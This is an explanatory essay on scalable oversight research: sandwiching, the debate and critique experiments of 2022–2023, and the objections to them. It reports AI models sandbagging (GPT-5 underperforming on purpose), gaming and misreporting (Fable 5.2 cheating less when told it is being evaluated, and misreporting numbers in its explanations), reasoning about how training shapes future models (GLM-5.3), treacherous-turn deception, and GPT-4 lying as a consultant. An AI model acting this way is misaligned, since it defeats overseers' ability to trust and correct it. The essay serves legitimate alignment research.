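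Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $16.6 million in resulting grants across all the research directions, with no separate figure for human feedback. The grants were awarded in April 2022, and a later update raised the total from about $14.5 million. Samuel Bowman of New York University, who led the 2022 study of scalable oversight at Anthropic, was one of the recipients for human feedback.

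Sandwiching caught on slowly. A reviewer of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* found that little such work had followed in the 20 months or so after the post appeared, although Bowman's group was working on a version in which models replaced people. Many others were using human feedback to make language models do useful things. The reviewer suspected that researchers were less interested in experiments that deliberately handicap a model to understand it better.

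## Objections raised in 2021 and the replies

Cotra answered six objections in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, and readers raised more in comments on her draft and under the published post. Few of these objections were reasons to wait for better models, since most of them, if correct, would count against this kind of work in any year. The worry about deception was partly a reason to wait, because it implied that researchers could not yet find the behaviour they most needed to study.

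### Deception that appears only in capable models

Critics worried most about a treacherous turn, in which a model realises that it is in training and behaves helpfully because its developers would otherwise change it. Once out of training, it pursues its own aims. Someone might learn to get excellent health advice from GPT-3 and still know nothing about supervising such a model.

Cotra agreed that her list of projects was weak on treachery. She was very uncertain how much near-term work would help, but she didn't think other research was doing much better. Only some of the theoretical work aimed at a lasting answer to treachery, and nobody knew whether it would succeed. She also thought that a good part of the risk from AI came from more mundane failures, which practice could help with. She expected smaller cases, which she called "mini-treachery", to appear before a full treacherous turn,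 and researchers could look for these in real models and study them.

One commenter argued that researchers should hurry to do this work while models are useful but can't yet deceive. The commenter expected there to be a range of model sizes where this holds, because a model that only gives good advice should be simpler than one that gives good advice and later betrays its users. Another commenter replied that nobody had proved this. An earlier post had shown that, under certain assumptions, the smallest circuit that solves some task will behave deceptively.

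Smaller cases have since turned up. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* described GPT-5 sometimes underperforming on purpose to keep abilities it needed for a longer-term goal. GPT-5 did such things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

A finding from October 2026 bears more directly on the objection. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that while reading ordinary test transcripts at Apollo, they noticed GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoning about how its actions would shape future models, although nothing in the test mentioned training. For example, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later. A model would need to reason like this to fake good behaviour effectively throughout training.

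GLM-5.3 showed one of the skills that treachery requires, but this was not treachery, because the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Researchers could still read its reasoning. Højmark and Newman suspect the skill developed during reinforcement learning, out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward. They want researchers to look for it throughout training as well as in the finished model.

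Cotra's prediction looks right so far, but so does part of the objection. These examples come from models released five or six years after GPT-3, and sandwiching experiments on GPT-3 would probably have revealed nothing about them. Such behaviour can also appear quickly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour cut cheating from 34% to 7% in version 5.2, but made almost no difference in version 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and its author calls it very tentative.

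Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an inference similar to Cotra's. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's newer models, partly on the basis of experience with earlier ones. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they can, lessons from one generation may not hold for the next, and researchers would have to test each new generation to catch the early cases that Cotra expected.

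### Rewarding answers that look good

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought the most likely failure was that people would get something designed to look good to them without being good. He expected any project that measured its success entirely by human approval to be "completely and totally doomed". He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their output would be optimised to impress people, including investors and engineers.

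He liked the sandwiching part of the proposal best, because the experts' check at the end could expose this failure. But he put an 80% probability on nobody being able to solve the sandwiching problem in a way that worked across different fields without a major conceptual advance. He still thought the experiments were worth doing, because failed attempts might lead to some of that advance. Cotra agreed that they might. She doubted that shortcuts would produce the most impressive results, and said nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard, because few people had worked on it.

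Wentworth replied that people had centuries of experience with very similar problems. For example, a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but knows little law, while the lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants. The owner corresponds to the overseer, the lawyer to the model, and a business owner who also knows contract law to the expert. Wentworth expected the owner who knew contract law to end up with a much better contract. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could or couldn't write code, and with people taking out mortgages.

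Another commenter suggested that an owner who studied the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. That is too much work for one contract, but iterated amplification, which Ought had been testing, is supposed to provide something similar. Wentworth saw no reason to expect many people thinking briefly to equal one person thinking for a long time, and Ought's relay experiment had done little to settle whether they could.

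The analogy is good evidence that honest advice and good intentions aren't enough, but weaker evidence about what an overseer could do with a model. A client can't ask a thousand copies of a lawyer the same question, or retrain the lawyer after a bad contract. The 80% prediction is hard to score because people could disagree about whether, for example, a new form of debate counts as a major conceptual advance.

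The more general worry about appearances has held up well. Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat when peralice ran it on a larger set of tests. The automatic grader flagged a few solutions, and a person who read Fable's explanations initially thought the grader was mistaken, but it was right. In its explanations, Fable had misreported some of the numbers in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Checking the code exposed this, but an overseer who couldn't read code would have needed another way to find it.

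A different commenter questioned whether sandwiching could work for moral advice. Doctors mostly agree on what counts as good medical advice, so their judgement can serve as an answer key. On abortion, the overseers might disagree with the chosen experts without either group being mistaken, and success would then mean training a model to contradict its overseers' values. Cotra thought it mattered more whether the people judging an answer could tell what was going on, whatever the subject. That is a reason to include some moral questions, but it leaves open whose answers should be the key. Sandwiching seems best suited to questions on which the experts have a good claim to be right.

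### Training a model without seeing inside it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Evan Hubinger, then a researcher there, commented on a draft in early March 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3's unused medical knowledge was a good example of the problem, but he disliked the proposed remedy of training with human feedback, because it only acts on the model from outside. He wanted researchers to find where the knowledge was in the network and make GPT-3 use it, which nobody knew how to do. He wrote that everyone would die if people understood superhuman systems as poorly as they understood GPT-3.

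Hubinger thought the most valuable direction in ordinary machine learning was research into what happens inside language models. Rohin Shah, who joined the discussion, explained how it could help with training. If whoever gives the feedback can see how a model reasons, they can reward right answers reached for the right reasons, which should make treachery less likely.

Cotra was interested, but doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would keep working once models used concepts that people didn't understand. She was also wary of rewarding models for looking good on those tools, because this might teach them to look good without being good. Hubinger thought a careful overseer could manage that risk unless the model was trying to fool the tools, in which case he thought people had already lost. Cotra changed her description of the challenge to put less emphasis on human feedback, and added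 a footnote about finding out what models are thinking.

Yudkowsky partly supported sandwiching, though he considered it a separate problem. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, on a subject where people who are harder to fool can check the result. He thought this could show whether a method worked if the model was too weak to fool the checkers and the researchers didn't try too many times. With enough attempts, they might choose a method that merely happened to get past the checkers.

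Yudkowsky also wanted researchers to state which conditions might have been necessary for their success. For example, the model might not yet have understood human psychology in detail, or the training might have pushed it only gently towards higher scores. A method that worked under those conditions might fail without them. This supports running the experiments early, because the check stops working once models can fool the checkers, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from a success. Even so, Yudkowsky was willing to ask other funders, or possibly MIRI, to pay for a proposal as good as the summarisation study if Open Philanthropy turned it down.

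By 2026, developers could see some of what he had asked to see. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined transcripts of its automated tests using tools that read a model's internal state. A judge then scored whether the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high on this measure in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the suspicion had changed the model's behaviour.

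A model's written reasoning also gives only a partial view. OpenAI found that late in one model's reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning about how the tests worked became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was in training.

These tools support the complaint that behaviour alone can mislead. But they don't replace oversight experiments, because a layperson who knows that a model suspects a test can't judge from that whether its medical advice is sound. This disagreement is mostly about what to work on, and waiting for a more capable model wouldn't resolve it.

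### Work that companies would do anyway

Cotra wanted to make models as useful as possible, and so does any company that sells them. Critics could therefore suspect her of presenting product development as safety research, or say that the work would happen without help from people worried about catastrophe.

She replied that a company looks for the easiest profitable tasks, uses the best available supervisors, adds whatever special rules a product needs, and can simply build a bigger model. Her recipe ruled out most of these shortcuts, and sandwiching deliberately makes the task harder by keeping the most qualified people out of the training. She thought a good project should impress someone who understands machine learning with what it got a model to do.

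She also thought the work was less crowded than it looked. Most commercial money went into specialised systems such as self-driving cars, or into making general models bigger. She guessed that projects using human demonstrations or feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. She thought more people might make each newcomer more useful, because a field with almost nobody in it has no mentors and no one to hire.

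Hubinger worried more about wasted effort than about companies. He thought that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, and he would rather have people work directly on getting it to answer truthfully. Cotra feared that a call for honesty would lead researchers to correct errors that people could already spot. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still expected "a lot of useless product engineering". They agreed that the summarisation study was a good example of what they both wanted.

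One commenter raised the objection again in the discussion of *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, arguing that companies would make training models beyond what people can judge a top priority as soon as it became practical. The commenter concluded that alignment researchers should instead work on something companies would neglect.

Sandwiching started slowly while ordinary human feedback spread quickly, which supports each side on a different part of the work. This is roughly what one would expect from Cotra's distinction between easy and hard problems. But it counts against her backup plan of continuing with projects like the summarisation study, since those were the projects that companies had most reason to do themselves.

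### Speeding up investment in AI

One objection was that even if the researchers never built a bigger model, they might show how useful existing ones could be to investors, who might then pay for bigger ones. Cotra replied with a rough estimate that spending on AI was tens of billions of dollars a year, about 100 times the spending on the kind of work she was proposing.

If AI as a whole receives $30 billion and alignment work receives $300 million, another $3 million would increase the alignment work by 1%. To make AI as a whole grow by 1% too, that $3 million would have to attract $300 million in new investment, or $100 for every dollar spent. Cotra thought this was possible but unlikely, since it is hard to get a hundredfold return even when you are trying to. Some of the researchers would also be replacing people who would have done similar work for profit, and their results might move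 some money from making models bigger to making them more helpful. She also wasn't fully convinced that faster progress in AI would be bad overall.

The calculation assumes that 1% more AI investment does roughly as much harm as 1% more alignment work does good. Anyone who thinks faster progress is much more dangerous than that would worry even if each dollar of alignment work attracted far less than $100 of AI investment. The calculation is also of little use for estimating the effect of a single striking result. Cotra conceded that exciting demonstrations are much more likely than written arguments to attract investment, and said the objection probably reduced her enthusiasm somewhat. The reader who chose her post for the forum's curated list was not persuaded, and thought that people worried about AI risk had previously had 100 times the effect their numbers would suggest.

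Within a few years, the critics had a better example than any available in 2021. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022, and investment in AI then rose sharply. It's hard to say how much of that rise came from the feedback rather than from larger models, but a hundredfold effect no longer seems far-fetched for one very successful product. However, this is evidence about ordinary human feedback, and a sandwiching experiment, which holds back the best supervisors, is much less likely to set off a similar rise in investment.

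This objection, unlike most objections to doing the work at all, also gives some reason to wait. A demonstration influences investors most when they don't yet know what models can do, and later demonstrations probably influence them less.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects more broadly that developers shouldn't build systems to do work that people can't judge, such as running a company. It argues that learning to supervise such systems mostly makes them more capable. One commenter replied that the danger comes from systems that are intelligent enough to run a company, whether or not anyone uses them for it. In the commenter's view, if developers keep building such systems but avoid scalable oversight research, they will train them on whatever results are easy to measure, which encourages cheating. The commenter would rather persuade people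 to stop building larger models.

The author later added that the main problem was circular reasoning, because people would trust a system after checking it with an AI assistant that they had not shown to be safe. Sandwiching avoids this as long as human experts can make the final check, but the problem returns once models pass the upper threshold.

### Testing one long-term solution instead

Hubinger and several others preferred experiments designed to test a particular long-term plan, usually Christiano's. Part of that plan was to learn how to get a model to tell people everything it knows. Hubinger argued that researchers working directly on this problem could try many techniques quickly, while those who also had to produce something useful would spend much of their time on the details of one task. He was also less convinced by the other benefits Cotra had described.

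Cotra's reply was mostly practical. She thought few people understood Christiano's ideas well enough to design a good test of them, or to tell whether a test had been useful, and that the plan might look quite different within a year or two. She thought people should test it in close collaboration with him, which would limit how many could take part. She also wanted to involve people who cared about the long-term risk but didn't believe in any existing theory. She and Hubinger both doubted that everything Christiano was aiming for was possible, but they thought people would learn a lot from the attempt.

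Yudkowsky's advice on funding supported Cotra's case, although he thought there was no chance of finding a simple, lasting solution in time. He said that about 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well, so he preferred to describe the problem precisely and let applicants choose how to attack it.

Another commenter objected to the timing. He thought it was probably easier to work out the practical details from a good theory than to work out a theory from the details, so building tools before knowing their purpose would waste time, especially if powerful AI was coming soon. He also feared that newcomers would choose experiments because these offered more jobs and prestige, and that the work would drift away from the original problem. His argument supports waiting for better theory, however capable models become in the meantime. It counts most against specialised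 tools, because knowing how to train raters and check their work would be useful under many theories, provided those theories still used human feedback.

Testing a specific solution and practising on existing models were easier to combine than the argument suggested. Cotra later described how simple training methods could lead to an AI takeover, and a reader asked whether she had given up on her 2021 proposal. She said she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching". She had deliberately written about naive methods, and thought that carefully designed forms of debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling (training models to help people judge other models) could make a significant difference. Researchers could use sandwiching to test these methods.

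## The first sandwiching experiments, 2022

Cotra had guessed that sandwiching might become possible within a couple of years. In November 2022, about 20 months after her post, Bowman and colleagues published the first experiment based on it. They mainly wanted to know whether any existing tasks were suitable, meaning that careful people did badly at them alone and much better with a model's help, and they used no sophisticated oversight method. Earlier that year, researchers at New York University and OpenAI had tried two other ways of helping people judge answers: giving them arguments for competing answers, and having a model point out flaws.

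### Exam questions and short stories

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants used it on two tests. One was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions taken mostly from practice exams for school pupils, university students and professionals. A typical question asked for the legal term for a condition in a deed that limits how buyers may divide the land. Bowman and colleagues expected the chatbot to know many facts that participants didn't, but to be poor at combining them.

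The other test was *QuALITY*, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to find out whether models could understand long texts. Writers read a whole story or article and wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. To find questions that couldn't be answered by skimming, the researchers gave five people less than a minute each with the text. A question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong but readers with unlimited time agreed on the answer. About half of the 6,737 questions were hard by this standard.

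Most educated English speakers can answer such questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes, while the chatbot had the full text. The gap between overseer and expert was therefore artificial, since the same person could have been the expert with more time. MMLU didn't need a time limit to create a gap, because participants didn't know many of the answers.

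Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it, and said how confident they were in each answer. They could reset the conversation whenever they liked, which helped because the chatbot seldom contradicted itself, so one mistake tended to affect everything it wrote afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's proposal in two ways, which they called relaxations. First, participants could talk to the model but couldn't retrain it or look inside it. Bowman and colleagues thought success under these limits would be nearly as good evidence as success in the full version, but a failure would have left open whether retraining could have helped. Second, they used an answer key instead of experts. This restricted the experiment to questions with one clear answer, and they couldn't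 measure how well the model would have done under an expert's supervision.

The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question, so that participants could see which approaches worked and would try more of them. They acknowledged that this removed one of the main difficulties, deciding without feedback that a method is reliable enough to use. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught participants much about the subjects, as their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But they learned to trust the chatbot's facts and distrust its arithmetic, probably with help from the feedback. Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have to learn this another way.

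### The scores

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined by vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, combined by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In its best condition, the model reasoned through each question 20 times and used the attempt that a reward model scored highest. People working with the chatbot still scored about ten percentage points higher. They recovered about 55% of the gap on MMLU, or (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), and about 63% on QuALITY. Copying the answers from the model's best condition would have recovered about 26% on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY, so the participants' own judgement accounted for roughly 30% and 22% of the gap, respectively.

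Neither expert figure is a good measure of what one expert would score. For MMLU, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) based its 89.8% estimate on the scores of the top 5% or so of real exam candidates where these were known, and on educated guesses for the other exams. The QuALITY figure is the accuracy of a majority vote among three people who read without a time limit. It's fairer to compare this with the vote of four assisted participants, which was right 86.0% of the time. By that comparison, the chatbot helped them recover about 83% of the gap.

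### How narrowly the model passed the lower threshold

These figures leave out one of the five participants on each test. Working alone, the person excluded from MMLU scored 84% and the person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, both far better than the model in its best condition. Bowman and colleagues couldn't fully rule out cheating, but from other dealings with them, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

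The researchers had a reasonable argument for excluding the two participants, because a sandwiching experiment needs overseers who lack something the model can provide, and these two apparently didn't. But they made the choice after seeing the scores, and it lowered the unaided averages. With all five included, the averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The model would still have been ahead, but by only about three points on MMLU, and only in its best condition. Bowman and colleagues also pointed out that without these two, they were less likely to see cases where the model was no help.

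When the researchers combined the remaining four participants' unaided answers on MMLU, giving more weight to confident ones, the result was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the model. With only 100 questions, the people's score could easily have been several points higher or lower, so this was effectively a tie. Combining answers hardly helped on QuALITY, presumably because none of the four had time to read the story.

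The model had therefore passed the lower threshold for a typical individual on MMLU, but not for one recruit in five or for a small group. This result depended heavily on the choice of overseers. Mechanical Turk workers had scored just 34.5% in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, so even a much weaker model would have passed the threshold if they had been the overseers. On QuALITY, the researchers could move the threshold by changing the time limit. People who wanted to start early could make an experiment possible by choosing weaker overseers or a shorter time limit, although neither makes the model any better at helping or misleading an overseer.

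### Confident mistakes

Access to the chatbot made people more accurate and more confident. On QuALITY, it also brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Unaided participants had an average confidence of 38% and were right 49% of the time, while those with the chatbot had an average confidence of 75% and were right 77% of the time. On MMLU, people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, as confidence rose from 54% to 80% and accuracy from 57% to 75%.

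The combined answers were more worrying. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, but it was right on only 81% of them. On QuALITY, it was right on 88% of 89 such questions. So about 16 of the 22 mistakes on MMLU and 11 of the 14 on QuALITY were made at 99% confidence. This was probably partly due to the voting rule, which multiplies people's probabilities and can therefore turn several fairly sure answers into an almost certain one. Even so, someone who had used the vote's confidence to decide which answers to check would have missed most of the errors.

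One conversation shows how this could happen. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of subjects in a 1939 psychology experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian. The participant first asked the chatbot about the experiment in general, then started again and asked whether a hands-off style had produced the most work, then started again and asked about an authoritarian one. The chatbot rejected both and favoured a democratic style, which the participant chose.

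Asking about each option separately, with a reset in between, was one of the techniques that participants had found most useful. It exposes a model that is guessing, because its answers change, but not a mistake that the model makes consistently. In this case the chatbot gave a small warning sign by describing authoritarian leadership as moderately productive in one conversation and as the least effective style in the next, but the participant either missed this or didn't think it mattered. A more capable model would probably give fewer such signs, and one that was trying to deceive the participant would have a reason to keep its answers consistent.

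### Where the extra accuracy came from

Bowman and colleagues thought their result was encouraging, but they didn't think that talking to a chatbot would be enough to oversee more capable systems. A later analysis of their data gives a further reason for doubt. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that assisted participants were less likely to get an MMLU question right when the conversation went beyond one exchange, and they found the same pattern in a replication. This may be partly because people talked for longer about harder questions, but it also fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the chatbot's answer to the rest.

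That strategy can work well without any skill at oversight. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 65% of the others right. The person scores about 75, which is ten points more than the model and close to what participants scored on MMLU. If the model gets 95% of the others right, the person scores between 96 and 97, barely more than the model, even though their judgement about when to trust it hasn't changed. The ten-point gain in this example comes from questions the person answers correctly and the model would get wrong, and there are fewer of those with each new model.

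To test this, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on which their own knowledge would be of little use, about medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose a set of which the model had answered exactly 75% correctly when asked directly. They also gave participants the techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better to copy the model's answers. In a second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They scored 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also got the model's suggestions about what to look up, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers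 even when those answers were wrong.

The comparison isn't exact, because these people weren't the same as Bowman's and most of those in the first study spent only a few minutes on each question. Still, it suggests that the 2022 result for MMLU depended on a temporary balance between people's knowledge and the model's.

The result for QuALITY is harder to explain away, since participants knew nothing about the stories beforehand. Many asked the chatbot for a passage that supported its answer, then searched the text to check that the passage was real. They didn't need to be experts to do this, and it should work with a better model as long as the overseer has the source. It wouldn't catch a model that quoted accurately but left out passages that counted against its answer. Ought's judges had often missed such omissions in 2020.

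Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected 7,336 conversations for *ChatBench* in which people used one of two newer models to answer MMLU questions. A model's accuracy when it worked alone did not predict how accurate people were when they used it. Researchers who want to know how much a new model helps people therefore have to repeat the experiment with that model.

### Written arguments about the same stories

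Bowman's group at New York University had already used QuALITY in two studies of debate in which people wrote the arguments. For the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. A writer read the whole story and wrote a short argument for one of two answers, supported by up to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

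The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds per question. They always had the story. In some cases they also saw the quotations for both answers, and in others the quotations and the arguments. The researchers had picked the tempting wrong answers in several ways, and accuracy varied a little with the method:

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
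| Story and quotations | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The quotations helped, but the arguments did not and may have done slight harm. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Judges were also somewhat more likely to choose an answer just because it had more quotations, which a dishonest debater could exploit.

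Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was missing something important, because neither writer could reply to the other. Their October 2022 follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues), added rebuttals by a new group of writers. This time the researchers tested 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards.

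Judges could also decline to answer, and the researchers later changed the scoring so that declining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure. The judges then declined about a fifth to a quarter of the questions and got 13% to 14% wrong, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges who saw arguments and those who didn't was statistically significant.

A weak model can't explain these results, because people wrote the arguments. The writers were competent, and when the researchers graded a sample of their arguments, the average was above 7 out of 10. By Irving and Askell's reasoning, a failure like this is more informative than a success would have been. Waiting for better models would not have fixed the experiment, but changing the format might have, for example by allowing longer exchanges or letting the judge ask questions.

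The studies don't rule out debate. The judges could read parts of the story, and with the quotations they were already right about three quarters of the time, so the arguments had to improve on direct evidence. Parrish and colleagues thought debate might still help with highly technical questions. In comments on *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), Bowman described the second study as a quick follow-up and said the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such tight limits on time and discussion. The following year, Michael and colleagues found that human debate helped judges more than human consultancy did on questions from the same collection. That doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because a single adviser who may be lying is a much easier baseline to beat than a set of quotations.

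### Criticism written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used a model to help people find flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text. They trained the model to imitate criticisms people had written of such summaries, then asked people to list everything wrong with a new one. Some worked alone, and others saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

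People with this help listed about 50% more flaws. Most of the additional ones were minor, and the researchers worried that people might be accepting bad criticisms. They could check this because some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and the writer of each had planted a flaw that was hard to spot and recorded what it was. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged about the same share of the listed criticisms to be valid in both cases, 73% without help and 71% with it.

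This is better evidence about oversight than the number of flaws alone, though people with help still missed more than half of the planted ones. The study wasn't a sandwiching experiment. The people judging the summaries could read the original text, and the whole task took at most about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that this left little room for the model to help, and that the result might not carry over to harder tasks. For most of the summaries, their only answer key was the opinions of people like those they were testing.

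Two smaller experiments went less well. In the first, people chose the better of two summaries, as raters do in RLHF. Criticisms written by other people made their choices significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's criticisms was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers gave up on this test because it needed so much work. This may be the study's most useful comparison for the timing dispute, because it suggests that the method could work and that the model was not yet a good enough critic. That gives some reason to expect better results from a later model.

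The researchers also simulated a very short debate, in which a summary counts as good if the model can't find a convincing objection to it. This method was worse than a model trained directly on people's verdicts at telling honest summaries from misleading ones. They noted that debate might start to work with larger models.

Of these studies, only the one by Saunders and colleagues compared models of different ability. They trained five, and the more capable ones wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious flaws. Only the larger models could use criticism to improve their answers. The researchers believed that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible". If so, anyone running the same experiment a few years earlier would have found little or no benefit and might have wrongly concluded that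 the idea was bad.

The researchers also tested whether a model could explain every flaw it could detect. They had it write two summaries and picked one in two ways, by the model's own estimate of which was less likely to contain a flaw and by having people check its written criticism of each. If the model's estimate picks better summaries, the model is responding to flaws that it doesn't put into words. The estimate did pick better summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models. Results varied between tasks, and in some artificial ones, such as adding six-digit numbers, the written criticisms did better. An overseer who relies on a model's criticisms will miss any flaws they leave out, and there was no clear sign in these five models that the problem would go away as models improved. However, the models had learned only by imitating people, and Saunders and colleagues didn't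 know whether the upward trend in the quality of criticism would continue if models learned by reinforcement instead.

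## Human debaters and the decision to wait for better models, 2023

After two negative results in 2022, Bowman's group at New York University still wanted to test debate between AI systems, but models could barely argue about a long story. In a talk in December 2023, Bowman said that until recently models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting". The group therefore hired people to debate, as OpenAI had done in 2018 when it moved its debate experiments from handwritten digits to images of cats and dogs.

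Michael and colleagues describe these debaters as a proxy for future AI systems. If someone who knows nothing about a subject can get close to expert accuracy by listening to two skilled people argue, they might also do so by listening to two capable models. The researchers accepted that existing models made poor debaters, but tested the method without waiting for better ones.

### Student debaters and judges who hadn't read the story

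Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, served as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. They argued about hard QuALITY questions on science fiction stories, and the researchers left out questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle. Each debate was between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In 91% of debates, judges began by giving each option a probability between 45% and 55%.

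Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns for as long as the judge wanted. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. On each turn, the judge could ask questions and gave an updated probability. Irving and Askell had worried that human liars would give themselves away. In this experiment, the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so the software showed the judge neither speech until both were finished.

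The researchers scored judges by this formula:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1, and one who is 90% sure of the correct answer after two more rounds scores about −0.25. A judge who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores below −3. The penalty for each round discouraged judges from continuing until they had, in effect, read the story.

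In consultancy, the comparison condition, the lone adviser had twice as much space per turn as each debater. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters or adviser, always with a human judge:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% correct (154 sessions) | 74% correct (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% correct (87 sessions) | 80% correct (76 sessions) |

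Some questions were faulty or open to argument, so Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5%. Human debate closed 80% of the gap between 50% and that maximum, and human consultancy closed 56%. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and used 61% as much quoted text. Judges of human debates saw an average of 3.5% of the story. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

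The ten-point advantage for debate is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy only in June, so a somewhat different mix of people took part in it. The p-value stayed just below the usual 0.05 cut-off when they adjusted for differences between judges.

A later study by the NYU group, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), lists the reasons Michael's team gave for getting a better result than Parrish and colleagues had in 2022: the debates could run longer, the judges couldn't read any of the story themselves, and the judges could question the debaters. People wrote the arguments in both years, so the improvement didn't depend on a better model.

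Judges were still too confident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Bowman thought there might not be much easy improvement left, because reaching 84% had already taken months of intensive work. Michael and colleagues were more hopeful. They noted that in a third of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, and thought that requiring one more round could easily fix this.

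### GPT-4 as a debater

GPT-4 had access to the whole story but used it badly. It quoted less than half as much new text per turn as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also rated it much worse at answering its opponent's arguments.

GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. Judges could tell it was arguing for the wrong answer once they caught it in a clumsy lie, but they still had some doubt when it was honest. So debate showed no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 partly because consultancy was unusually easy for judges.

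Michael and colleagues inferred that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. The four averages fit this, but neither GPT-4 score differs significantly from either human score. Their analysis of mistakes also gives the idea some support. In 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater hadn't used the evidence well, which should happen less often with more skilled debaters. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a more skilled adviser would presumably hide it better. But they acknowledged that a more skilled debater would also lie better.

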